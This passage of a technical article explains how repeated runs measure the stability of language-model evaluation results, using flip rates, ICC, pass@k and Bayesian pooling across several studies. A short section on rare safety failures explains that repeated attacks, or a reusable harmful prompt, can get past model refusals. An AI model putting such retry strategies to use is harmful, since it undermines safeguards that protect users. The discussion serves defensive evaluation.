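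The remedy is to retry the same failures without the change. Verma (2026) did this in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, which tested small coding models on 378 programming tasks. When a program failed, one version of the system showed the model its program and the test results and asked for a correction, up to eight times. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of tasks solved rose from 56.6% to 68.8%, an apparent gain of 12.2 points from feedback. But repeating the original request without mentioning the failure reached 74.9% with the same number of retries. Feedback did worse apparently because the model kept producing near-copies of its failed program. At 7 billion parameters, the two approaches were about equal. These models are too small to settle whether feedback helps the strongest current systems, but testing that would require the same control.

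### Showcase examples and error analyses

Papers often illustrate an improvement with the questions that improved most. These examples are likely to involve bad luck in the old condition, good luck in the new one, or both. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a comparison on five tasks in which one configuration led by 0.054 on average. Its advantage on one task was 0.300, which added 0.060 to the average, more than the overall lead. After three runs of each configuration, the difference on that task was zero and the overall lead had shrunk to 0.0035. The original gap on that task came from one unusually low score for the weaker configuration.

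In an error analysis, a single failure also doesn't show that a question is too hard for the pipeline. In the random pipeline, about 32 of A's 150 failures come from questions that A gets right 91% of the time. The record of such a run can still show what went wrong, such as a search that timed out or a misread table. But a record from the "broken" list doesn't show that reading more passages caused the failure. On fresh runs, the pipeline would answer the 40 questions on that list correctly 49% of the time under A and 53% of the time under B, the new setting.

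A list of changed answers based on single runs can include accidental changes and miss real ones, and repeated answers can help correct both errors. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two versions of the small Llama 3 model on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, sampling ten answers per question from each version. Comparing single answers at temperature 0 had flagged 329 questions as changed, but the ten-answer comparison found no reliable change on 83 of them. It found 425 reliable changes in total, including 179 that the single-answer comparison had missed.

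Those counts are rough. The ten answers were sampled at a higher temperature than the single ones, which could account for some of the mismatch. The stated threshold for a reliable change is also low, at a difference of 0.167, which a difference of two answers in ten exceeds. A question with a success probability of 0.5 under both versions would cross that threshold about half the time.

Cacioli also found that the direction of change depended on the old score. Of 454 questions with low scores under the old version, 163 reliably improved and none reliably got worse. Of 187 with high scores, 105 reliably got worse and none improved. Cacioli attributes this partly to regression to the mean. Dropping questions on which both versions scored exactly 0 or both scored exactly 1 also strengthens the pattern, because a question that scored 0 under the old version stays in the analysis only if it improved.

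### Hard subsets

The same effect applies to a "hard subset" of questions that a system failed, even when the selection uses many attempts. Xu and colleagues found 25 competition mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in all 128 attempts. In another 128 attempts, the same model, without further training, solved 7 of the 25, each exactly once. This is not surprising, because a problem with a success probability of 0.5% has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts, and then a 47% chance of being solved at least once in the next 128.

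Previous work had treated success on such a problem as a sign that training had expanded what the model could do. Across 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, the rate of these "expansions" averaged 17.6%, with a maximum of 36.4%. Three versions trained on their own majority answers had rates of 36.4%, 16.7% and 19.2%, all within the range for no training. Models trained on a stronger model's answers had rates between 54.5% and 66.7%, above that range, so the control did not eliminate every gain.

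The bias can also affect comparisons between systems. If a subset contains questions that systems A and B failed, any bad luck behind those failures lowers their scores on the subset but not the score of a new system C. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of language models as graders, had this problem in a subset of 245 items on which at least one of its seven graders had erred. The researchers acknowledged the bias and built a second subset of 139 items by altering the answers to make the choice harder, without selecting on the graders' mistakes.

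Researchers trying to improve a weak result on part of a benchmark can mistake variation between runs for a gain. *CausalOdyssey* found a small, unstable gain on one of its four patient collections, so it tried taking three rankings per patient and voting. This appeared to raise the score on that collection by 4.32 points when the system considered 10 candidates. With 30 candidates, the score fell by 0.27 points. The different number of candidates means this isn't an exact replication, but the paper attributes the 4.32-point gain to variation between single runs.

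A study can group questions by difficulty using one run and measure changes using different runs. For example, *Behind Aggregate Scores* tested whether language-model judges' close verdicts change more often. It took each verdict's margin from a third run of the default judge and left that run out when counting changes.

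## How stable individual answers have proved in repeated runs

Researchers who reran pipelines on the same questions have found flip rates from almost zero to just over 20%. Some of the results that look most stable come from studies that recorded only average scores, which can barely change even when many individual answers do. Few studies report the flip rate directly, but readers can often calculate it, or at least a range for it, from other published figures.

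### Coding agents

Bjarnason and colleagues tested six coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix a real software problem and automated tests check the fix. Each agent combined one of three open models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with one of two *scaffolds*, the programs that give a model its tools and pass back the results. Each agent did every task ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at the temperature its developers recommend, for a total of 60,000 attempts. For the same agent and temperature, the best and worst of the ten scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart.

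The figures for repeated success reveal more about individual tasks:

| Agent | Solved per attempt (pass@1) | Solved at least once in five (pass@5) | Solved five times in five (pass^5) | Mixed outcomes in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 37.4% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 27.1% |

The last column, pass@5 minus pass^5, is the share of tasks on which some of the five attempts passed and others failed. If one attempt differs from the other four, 4 of the 10 possible pairs disagree, and if the attempts split three to two, 6 of the 10 disagree. The flip rate is therefore between 40% and 60% of the last column, which is 15% to 22% for DeepSWE-preview and 11% to 16% for Devstral-2. The spread of DeepSWE-preview's run scores had only narrowed its flip rate to between 11% and 45%.

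These flip rates imply that DeepSWE-preview, after solving a task once, will solve it again on a fresh attempt 67% to 78% of the time. For Devstral-2, the figure is 87% to 91%.

Stability depended on the scaffold as well as the model. At temperature 0, Devstral-2 solved 63.8% of tasks per attempt with nano-agent, a minimal scaffold that the researchers wrote. With R2E-Gym, it solved only 35.4% per attempt but 60.3% at least once in five attempts. This agent therefore solved at least 24.9% of the tasks in some attempts but not in others.

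### How early two runs diverge

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared the transcripts of repeated runs token by token. With DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median first difference came at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and at token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it came at token 9 at temperature 1.0 and at token 32 at temperature 0. At both temperatures, the runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the transcript.

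In one example, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the Paginator class in the web framework Django. Two runs at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. The first run then continued with a plan to search for the class, and the second with a plan to check the source code. The first run picked a file without checking that it was the right one, searched only there, and inserted the method in a place that broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

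One pair of runs can't show whether the choice of words at token 94 decided the outcome. Many later choices also differed, and either opening might lead to success half the time. To find out, the researchers would have to restart the agent many times from each version of token 94 and compare the success rates.

Runs whose text diverges early often still have the same outcome. Devstral-2's transcripts diverged early, but on 73% of tasks its five attempts either all succeeded or all failed.

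### Questions that need tools or several documents

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran most of their systems 64 times on each question, enough to estimate the probability of success on each one quite well. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA has three levels of questions, from those that need at most one tool and about five steps to those that need long sequences of actions. FRAMES questions require facts from several documents. The intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of total variance due to differences between questions, ranged from 0.30 to 0.77.

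The researchers treat a higher ICC as a sign of a more consistent system. Their own results show why this can mislead. The flip rates below follow from the variances they report, and both models could search the web:

| GAIA level | GPT-4o: accuracy | GPT-4o: ICC | GPT-4o: flip rate | GPT-5: accuracy | GPT-5: ICC | GPT-5: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (53 questions) | 22.7% | 0.56 | 16% | 62.3% | 0.77 | 11% |
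| 2 (86 questions) | 23.2% | 0.66 | 12% | 54.2% | 0.75 | 13% |
| 3 (26 questions) | 6.6% | 0.30 | 9% | 44.2% | 0.63 | 19% |

At level 3, GPT-5's outcomes changed between runs about twice as often as GPT-4o's, even though its ICC is twice as high. Mustahsan and colleagues describe the higher ICC as a dramatic improvement in consistency. GPT-4o's runs seldom disagreed because it failed nearly every time on nearly every question. Its success probabilities were therefore almost all close to zero, which left little variance between questions and made its ICC low. With only 26 questions these flip rates are rough, but they don't support the claim that GPT-5 was the steadier of the two at this level.

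The ICC depends on the mix of questions as well as on the pipeline. Suppose a pipeline has a success probability of 0.9 on half the questions in a set and 0.1 on the other half. Its flip rate is 18% on both halves. The within-question variance is 0.09 and the between-question variance is 0.16, so the ICC is 0.64. Removing the easier half leaves only questions with the same success probability, so the between-question variance and the ICC fall to zero, even though the pipeline and its flip rate haven't changed.

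For the same reason, the paper's advice to trust an accuracy gain only if the ICC also rises is risky. GPT-5's gain of 37.6 points at level 3 is convincing because it is large compared with its standard error, and it would be just as real if the ICC had fallen.

Eight configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek answered 50 randomly chosen questions from FRAMES. The implied flip rates range from about 13% for GPT-4o with web search to 21% for Qwen3-235B. GPT-5 with web search had the highest accuracy (77%) and the lowest ICC (0.50), but its flip rate (18%) was lower than Qwen3-235B's.

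Some of this variation comes from outside the models being tested. Mustahsan and colleagues stopped any query that took more than 120 seconds and counted it as wrong, so a slow service could cause a model to fail a question it would have answered correctly. They also used a language model, o4-mini, to mark the answers. They expected variation in its marking to be minimal but did not measure it.

### Language models as judges

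In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judged which of two responses to a task was better. Each model compared the same pair 50 times at temperature 1.0, for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict, a share the study calls the "flip rate". This implies that two verdicts drawn at random for the same pair would disagree between 14% and 23% of the time, which is the measure used for the other studies.

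The disagreement was concentrated in about half of the tasks. On 14 tasks, an average of 2.9% of verdicts went against the majority. On the other 15, the average was 23.6%, and these tasks accounted for about nine-tenths of all minority verdicts. The overall mean of 13.6% therefore describes few of the tasks well. The median task had 4% minority verdicts with one judge and 6% with the other. On one reasoning task, GPT-4.1-mini gave its most common verdict in only 44% of trials, which was possible because the judges could also declare a tie.

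Verdicts tended to be less stable on coding, writing and reasoning tasks than on factual ones, but each category had only two to four tasks, and the differences between categories were not statistically significant for either judge. On ethics tasks, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict, while 27% of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts differed from its majority verdict.

The study also made the test deliberately hard by using pairs of responses of similar quality. The judges' average scores for the two sets were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Verdicts should change less when one response is clearly better. The study shuffled the order of the responses between trials, so some of the disagreement may come from judges favouring whichever response comes first. Keeping the same order might reduce the number of changed verdicts, but it would not remove that bias.

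The judges were also inconsistent when they scored responses one at a time. Repeated scores for the same response typically varied by 0.6 points around their average on the ten-point scale. The scores for the two responses to a task differed on average by only 0.19 points with one judge and 0.36 with the other, so a single pair of scores would often rank the responses in the wrong order.

### Steady averages in two studies

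The results appear much more stable in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues, 2026). Scrum is a method of organizing software teams, and its certification exams test a short official rulebook. The researchers ran GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 five times on 993 questions with each of three prompts. The standard deviation of the score was between 0.10 and 0.58 points, and the ranking of the models never changed.

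Vilar and colleagues compared the scores of whole runs and presented the result as a measurement of response stability, but they did not report how many individual answers changed. If the answers vary independently, the spread of the scores implies a flip rate of about 0.2% for the steadiest condition (Gemini with a plain prompt) and 7% for the least steady (GPT-5 mini with instructions to justify its answer from the rulebook). With only five runs, the estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the 7% estimate is about 2% to 14%.

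The models' high accuracy also limits how much their answers could have changed. GPT-5 mini got 92.4% of the questions right in its least steady condition, which caps its flip rate there at 14%. For a pipeline that is right 97% of the time, the cap is 6%. So the outcomes on these questions were probably fairly stable, particularly Gemini's, but the result is weak evidence about harder questions.

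Some of the stable answers were wrong. On one true-or-false question, about whether a team's list of planned work "might" commit to a goal, all three models answered "true" with all three prompts. The official answer is "false" because the rulebook makes the commitment mandatory.

*Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (Jourlin, 2026) reports similarly steady averages from a pipeline that answers questions by combining several facts. A small model, Phi-4, answers each question five times at temperature 0.7. The pipeline accepts an answer if at least four of the five agree on it, and otherwise usually asks a second model, GPT-OSS 20B, for five more. Three runs on the same 500 questions scored 55.2%, 54.6% and 55.2%, and Jourlin calls the variation extremely low.

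The three scores give almost no information about the stability of individual answers. They imply a flip rate of 1.2%, but with so few runs the 95% interval extends from 0.3% to 47%, close to the maximum of 49.5% possible at this accuracy.

Other figures in the paper suggest that Phi-4's individual answers varied a good deal. On about 45% of the questions, no more than three of its five answers agreed. Voting and the second model may have made the final answers more stable, but confirming this would require comparing those answers across the three runs. The share of questions that failed the agreement test was also nearly constant, at 45.4%, 45.6% and 45.6%. Jourlin takes this as evidence that agreement is a stable property of the model, but the share could stay the same even if different questions failed in each run.

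### Multiple-choice answers compared one by one

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, did compare individual answers, and in some conditions found almost no change. Most of their paper is about what happens when the answer options appear in a different order, which is what its "flip rate" measures. They also ran a smaller test in which nothing changed. Four models answered the same 100 questions from each of two benchmarks four times at temperature 0. MMLU covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and ARC-Challenge has school science questions. The table gives the number of questions, out of 100, on which a model chose the same option all four times:

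| Model | MMLU, letter only | MMLU, reasoning first | ARC, letter only | ARC, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97 | 88 | 100 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99 | 79 | 100 | 92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 73 | 99 | 93 |

When the models replied with just a letter, their answers were very stable across repeated runs. GPT-4.1 mini never changed its letter-only answer to any of 100 MMLU questions when nothing else changed. Because this result is based on individual answers, it is good evidence that some pipelines vary little between reruns, but it doesn't show that the answers would stay the same if the question changed slightly. In the main experiment, which used 1,140 questions, reordering the options changed GPT-4.1 mini's answer at least once on 20% of them.

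In one condition of the same test, the model reasoned its way to an answer without seeing the options, and a second call then matched that answer to one of them. Llama-3.1-8B got 60, 59, 57 and 58 of the 100 MMLU questions right in its four runs, but its answers to 31 of the questions differed across the runs. Someone who saw only the scores would probably have considered this pipeline stable.

### Why the results differ

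Temperature explains part of the difference between studies. When *The Coin Flip Judge?* lowered it from 1.0 to 0, the share of verdicts that disagreed with the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The true drop is probably a little smaller, because the study ran only ten trials per task at temperature 0, and small samples tend to overstate the majority. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of the 29 tasks and split evenly on one.

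Lowering the temperature had no such effect on the coding agents. For all six, the standard deviation of the score was at least as large at temperature 0 as at the recommended setting, though these estimates are rough because each comes from ten runs. A likely reason is that a coding agent writes thousands of tokens, so runs that first differ at token 56 have almost as much room to diverge as runs that first differ at token 5. A judge may write only a short verdict, which often ends before any rounding difference affects it. The lower temperature also cut DeepSWE-preview's average score with nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%.

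Hanna and Feng provide the cleanest evidence about output length because they kept the models, questions and temperature the same. Asking for reasoning before the answer made every model in the table less repeatable on both benchmarks. Longer output gives two runs more chances to diverge, which can lead them to different answers. But reasoning also made most of the models more accurate, so avoiding it for the sake of stability would usually lower accuracy. On the full set of MMLU questions, reasoning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 59% to 66% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 82% to 89%.

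Longer tasks are not always less stable, though. Azevedo, Lima and Faria (2026), in *ARIA*, tested a system of several agents that operates a car's touchscreen and reports whether each function works. The researchers repeated six test scenarios five times with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Scenario | Average model calls per run | Verdicts in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Status bar | 18 | 5 working |
| Bluetooth switch | 26 | 5 working |
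| System settings | 41 | 4 working, 1 error |
| Search for the seats app | 42 | 4 working, 1 error |
| Language selection | 67 | 5 faulty |
| Wi-Fi access point switch | 80 | 1 working, 2 faulty, 2 errors |

The longest scenario was the least stable, as Azevedo and colleagues expected, but the second longest gave the same verdict every time. Six scenarios are too few to establish a relationship between length and stability, and the number of calls is partly a result of instability, since the system makes extra calls when it runs into difficulty. Azevedo and colleagues also state that runs which reached a verdict never contradicted each other, but in the Wi-Fi scenario the system found that the switch worked in one run and found a fault in two. The system's record was perfect on language selection, which really was faulty. This is limited reassurance, because a system that readily reports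 faults will often be consistent when a fault exists, and in its first pass over a larger set of scenarios this one reported faults in 10 of the 19 working functions for which it reached a verdict.

Mustahsan and colleagues also ran o4-mini deep research, an agent built for long searches, eight times on each question. Its flip rates were about 13% on FRAMES and 19% on GAIA, within the range of the ordinary models. A long search may improve stability because it gives an agent more ways to find the right document.

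Difficulty probably matters at least as much. Outcomes are stable when a pipeline nearly always succeeds, as on the Scrum questions, or nearly always fails, as GPT-4o did on GAIA's hardest level. They change most on questions the pipeline only sometimes gets right. A more capable model can therefore have a higher flip rate if it sometimes solves problems that a weaker model never solves. GPT-5 flipped less often than GPT-4o on GAIA's easiest level, about as often on the middle level, and more often on the hardest. The models Hanna and Feng tested also changed their answers more on MMLU than on ARC-Challenge, where they were more accurate.

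The grader could explain part of the remaining difference. The Scrum and multiple-choice studies compared each reply with a fixed answer key, so only the reply could vary. On GAIA and FRAMES, o4-mini marked the replies, which adds an unknown amount of variation. It only had to decide whether a reply contained a known answer, an easier task than the one in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, so its verdicts may not have changed as often. Substantial flip rates can also occur without a language-model grader, as they did in the coding results, where automated tests marked the attempts.

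No study varied temperature, length, difficulty and grading together, so their relative importance is uncertain. The flip rates are also specific to the models tested. The coding results cover three open models from 2025, the judge results cover two small OpenAI models, and the newest systems in the other studies include GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of these studies reran a model released in the second half of 2026. Newer models should be steadier on questions that have become easy for them, but GPT-5's results on GAIA suggest that many outcomes will still change between runs on questions they have only just begun to solve.

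## Measuring per-question stability from repeated runs

A team that keeps the mark from every run can calculate the flip rate directly instead of reconstructing it from published scores. This requires at least two runs, because p_i² is the chance that two runs both get question i right.

### Six questions, four runs

Suppose a team runs each of N = 6 questions K = 4 times, and c_i is the number of runs that answer question i correctly. The four runs of a question form six pairs. A pair disagrees when one answer is right and the other is wrong, so c_i(K − c_i) of the six pairs disagree.

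| Question | Runs right (c_i) | Success rate | Pairs that disagree | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 of 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 of 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 3 of 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 of 6 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2.17 | 0.542 | 0.194 | 0.639 | 0.444 |

The flip rate is the average share of pairs that disagree, and the within-question variance is half of it:

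flip rate = average of 2c_i(K − c_i) / (K(K − 1)) = (3/6 + 4/6) / 6 = 0.194

within-question variance = 0.194 / 2 = 0.097

For the between-question variance, the team starts with the spread of the six success rates. Their squared distances from 0.542 add up to 1.052, and dividing by N − 1 gives 0.210. Some of this spread is luck, because each rate comes from only four runs. On average, luck adds the within-question variance divided by K, so the team subtracts that amount:

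between-question variance = 0.210 − 0.097/4 = 0.186

ICC = 0.186 / (0.186 + 0.097) = 0.66

Wang divides by N instead of N − 1, which makes almost no difference on a benchmark with hundreds of questions. Here, dividing by N would lower the between-question variance to 0.151 and the ICC to 0.61.

Six questions are enough to show the arithmetic, but too few to measure a pipeline's flip rate well. The flip rate here has a standard error of 0.12, calculated by applying the usual formula to the six shares of disagreeing pairs.

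### Why few runs need a correction

Putting each question's observed success rate into p(1 − p) and averaging the results gives an estimate that is too low. With K runs per question, the estimate is on average (K − 1)/K of the true value, which is half for two runs and nine-tenths for ten. For the six questions it is 0.073, three-quarters of the correct 0.097.

To see why, take a question with p = 0.5, whose variance is 0.25, and run it twice. Half the time the two runs agree, so the observed rate is 0 or 1 and the shortcut gives 0. The other half of the time they differ, and it gives 0.25. The shortcut therefore averages 0.125, half the true variance.

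Adding questions doesn't reduce the bias, because it is the same for every question and averaging preserves it. Wang showed this on MATH500 by drawing five answers at a time from 1,000 stored answers per question, to imitate a small study of two models. Without the correction, the estimated between-question variance of the paired differences was still about 70% off with 2,000 resampled questions. The error was large because two similar models have nearly the same success probability on most questions, so chance accounts for most of the observed differences.

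Missing corrections can also make a measure seem to need more runs than it does. Mustahsan and colleagues print a formula for between-question variance that leaves out the subtraction. Their ICC for GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest level fell from 0.428 with two runs per question to 0.304 with 64, and they advise at least 32 runs for complex tasks. The missing subtraction alone would lower the ICC from about 0.48 to 0.30, so it can account for the whole decline. With the correction, the estimate would average about 0.30 for any number of runs, though it would be noisier with fewer runs.

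The corrected between-question variance can come out negative when the questions are about equally hard. A negative value means the observed spread is no larger than chance would produce, not that the calculation is wrong.

### pass@k and pass^k from the same marks

With K runs, a team can estimate pass@k and pass^k for any k up to K by counting the possible selections of k runs. Bjarnason and colleagues use these formulas, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a:

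pass@k = average of 1 − C(K − c_i, k) / C(K, k)

pass^k = average of C(c_i, k) / C(K, k)

The pipeline succeeded on question 4 in two of the four runs. Of the six possible pairs of runs, one contains both successes and one contains both failures, so the question's pass^2 is 1/6 and its pass@2 is 5/6.

Putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k also gives a biased estimate of pass@k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows this by simulation and finds that the counting formula is unbiased. For the six questions, the biased method gives a pass@2 of 0.615 instead of 0.639.

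When k = 2, the difference between the two measures is the flip rate. If at least one of two runs is right but not both, exactly one is right and the runs disagree:

pass@2 − pass^2 = 0.639 − 0.444 = 0.194

pass^2 is also the estimate of the average of p_i². Subtracting it from the average score gives the within-question variance, 0.542 − 0.444 = 0.097.

### What each measure leaves out

| Measure | Value for the six questions | What it measures | What it leaves out |
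|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.194 | How often a rerun changes the mark | Which questions change, and whether the stable ones are right |
| Total agreement over four runs | 0.667 | Share of questions with the same mark every time | How divided the other questions were |
| ICC | 0.66 | How well one run separates easy questions from hard ones | The amount of variation, since the ICC also depends on the mix of questions |
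| pass^4 | 0.333 | How often four attempts all succeed | Whether the other questions fail always or only sometimes |
| G-Pass@4 with a threshold of 75% | 0.5 | How often at least three of four attempts succeed | How far above or below the threshold a question is |

Total agreement falls as the number of runs rises, even if the pipeline stays the same. A question with p = 0.9 has an 82% chance of getting the same mark in two runs and a 35% chance in ten. A study with ten runs will therefore show lower agreement than one with three, unless it uses the counting formulas to report agreement for a smaller k. The flip rate always refers to two runs, so it is the easiest of these measures to compare between studies.

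*G-Pass@k* is the chance that at least a chosen share of k attempts succeed. A threshold of 100% makes it pass^k, and any threshold low enough to require only one success makes it pass@k. G-Pass@k suits a user who can tolerate an occasional failure, but someone has to choose the threshold. For the six questions, its value is 0.667 at 50%, 0.5 at 75% and 0.333 at 100%.

None of these measures can replace the marks on individual questions. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) objects that averaging runs or reporting pass@k hides the disagreement on individual items that caused the instability. Arawjo's free package, evalstats, reports the variance for each question and the ICC when a user supplies repeated runs. Arawjo tests the package's single-run intervals thoroughly but leaves validating its repeated-run intervals to later work.

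### Agreement between free-text answers

For free text, the team can measure agreement as the share of answer pairs that mean the same thing. Suppose four runs give the date of a treaty as 1987, 1987, 1978 and 1992, and 1987 is right. Only one of the six pairs has the same answer, so agreement is 0.17. Comparing right/wrong marks instead would give 0.33, because the two wrong answers would also count as a match.

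A person or a language model has to judge whether two longer answers match, and mistakes in that judgement change the measured disagreement. If 10% of pairs differ, and the judge identifies all of those but also marks 5% of the matching pairs as different, the measured disagreement will be 14.5%. A judge can also accept that answer A matches B and B matches C but reject the match between A and C, so averaging over pairs is safer than sorting the answers into groups.

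Agreement in meaning is most useful when measured alongside correctness. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) took 50 answers from Llama 3.1 70B to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They found 18 problems on which the model was right at most 10% of the time but its answers agreed closely in meaning. When they checked these by hand, 44% were mislabelled or ambiguous. If a model consistently gives the same "wrong" answer, the answer key may therefore be wrong, which correctness scores alone would not show.

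### A stable set and a stable question

A few repeats over many questions are enough to estimate average stability. In the earlier example of 500 questions run twice, the 95% interval for a flip rate of 22.5% was about 19% to 26%. But question 17 has only two marks, and using the other 499 questions to estimate its stability requires further assumptions.

The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval shows how little a few runs reveal about one question:

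| Result on one question | 95% interval for its success probability |
|---|---|
| 5 right out of 5 | 0.48 to 1 |
| 10 right out of 10 | 0.69 to 1 |
| 7 right out of 10 | 0.35 to 0.93 |
| 70 right out of 100 | 0.60 to 0.79 |

The lower end of the first interval is 0.48 because a question with that success probability produces five straight successes 2.5% of the time. The interval includes 0.5, the least stable value possible, so five successes in five runs don't show that a question is stable. In a set of 500 questions that all had p = 0.5, about 31 would get the same mark five times in a row, and a list of "stable questions" from such a study would contain only questions whose marks matched by chance.

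To show that a success probability is at least some value p, a team needs enough straight successes, n, that a question at p would rarely produce them. With a one-sided 95% standard, the condition is

pⁿ ≤ 0.05

Showing with 95% confidence that a question's success probability is above 0.9 takes 29 runs without a failure, and showing that it is above 0.99 takes 299. If one run fails, the 0.9 claim needs 46 runs in total. A question with a true success probability of 0.99 still has a 25% chance of at least one failure in 29 runs, so a single failure in those runs isn't evidence that the true value is below 0.9.

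These numbers assume independent runs of an unchanged pipeline, with no stored replies.

### Rare safety failures

The same arithmetic applies to a prompt that asks for something harmful. If a model refuses it 299 times in a row, the team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on that prompt is at most 1%. A service that receives the prompt 10,000 times a day could still fail 100 times a day. Showing that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 consecutive refusals. In both cases, n runs without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/n.

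Running many different prompts once each measures the average failure rate across prompts, not how stable the answer to each prompt is. If a team samples 299 harmful prompts at random, runs each once and sees no failures, it can conclude that the average failure rate over such prompts is at most 1%. But the model could still always refuse 99% of the prompts and always comply with the other 1%, in which case an attacker who found one of those prompts could reuse it successfully every time.

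Attackers can retry, so *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* also uses the pass@k formula for attacks, counting an attack as successful if at least one of k attempts works. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Bayesian methods still require many runs. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies them to behaviour such as harmful output. A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes which failure rates are plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, 298 clean runs are enough to give a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, one run fewer than the non-Bayesian calculation requires. Reducing the number further requires a prior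 that contains more information about the failure rate.

### Counting every run as a new question

With 6 questions and 4 runs, it is tempting to treat the 24 marks as 24 independent results. The standard error of the average score would then be

√(0.542 × 0.458 / 24) = 0.102

This is wrong for either kind of claim. For a claim about a wider population of questions, the standard error is

√(between-question variance / N + within-question variance / (NK)) = √(0.186/6 + 0.097/24) = 0.187

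If a claim covers only these six questions, the first term does not apply and the standard error is 0.064. The pooled figure is therefore too small for a claim about the wider population of questions and too large for a claim about these six.

The four runs of a question share its difficulty, so the earlier formula for grouped questions applies, with the runs as the group and the ICC as the correlation. When the team generalizes to a wider population of questions, pooling the runs makes the standard error too small by a factor of about √(1 + (K − 1) × ICC), where K is the number of runs per question. This factor grows as the team adds runs.

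Mustahsan and colleagues give the pooled formula for their standard error, but they also warn that pooling individual trials violates independence, and they give the correct variance formula later in the paper. They did not use the pooled formula for their published intervals. For GPT-4o on GAIA's easiest level, with 53 questions and 64 runs, the pooled formula gives a 95% interval of 21.3% to 24.1%. The published interval matches the correct formula and is about six times as wide, from 14.0% to 31.4%. A reader who applied the pooled formula to the same data would be far too confident in the result.

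The team averages the K marks on each question and applies the ordinary standard-error formula to the N averages. For the six questions, this gives √(0.210/6) = 0.187, with no need to separate the variances. The uncorrected 0.210 is correct here because random variation in the four runs is part of the error in the overall average.

### Borrowing strength from other questions

If 29 runs of every question are too expensive, a team can use the other questions to improve its estimate for each one. A common method assumes that all the success probabilities come from one beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and uses the observed marks to choose its mean and spread. The estimate for each question is then a weighted average:

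estimate = w × (question's own success rate) + (1 − w) × (average of all questions)

w = K × ICC / (1 + (K − 1) × ICC)

With four runs and an ICC of 0.66, w is 0.88. The estimate for a question with four successes falls from 1 to 0.95, and the estimate for a question with none rises from 0 to 0.06. Six questions are too few to fit the distribution properly, so these figures only illustrate the method. If the ICC were 0.1 and the average were the same, w would be 0.31 and the estimate for a question with four successes would be only 0.68, because a perfect record is mostly luck when questions hardly differ.

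*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) uses a model of this kind to compare 100 candidate "skills" that an AI agent wrote for itself. Each skill gets only a handful of right-or-wrong tests per task, too few to rank the skills by raw counts. The researchers also refit the model to simulated pools in which all the skills are equally good. The same check is sensible for questions, because it shows how much apparent variation the method produces when there are no real differences.

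*HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, extends the idea to several levels. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, group repeats within questions, questions within subjects, and subjects within broader domains, and they can analyse several models together. The success probability enters the model through its *logit*, ln(p/(1 − p)), which the analyst writes as a sum of effects:

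logit(p) = overall level + effect of the model + effect of the subject + effect of the question

The analysis partly pools the effects in each group, so a low score on one reasoning test lowers the estimate for another. According to Luettgau and colleagues, this gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 results per evaluation.

To measure per-question stability, the statistical model must include an effect for each question. A model with only subject-level effects treats repeated runs of one question as independent, which repeats the pooling error. Even with question effects, the model assumes that runs of the same question are independent given that question's effect, that effects add on the logit scale, and that the priors are reasonable. Analysts often give the question effects a bell-shaped distribution, which fits poorly when a pipeline always solves most questions and never solves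 the rest.

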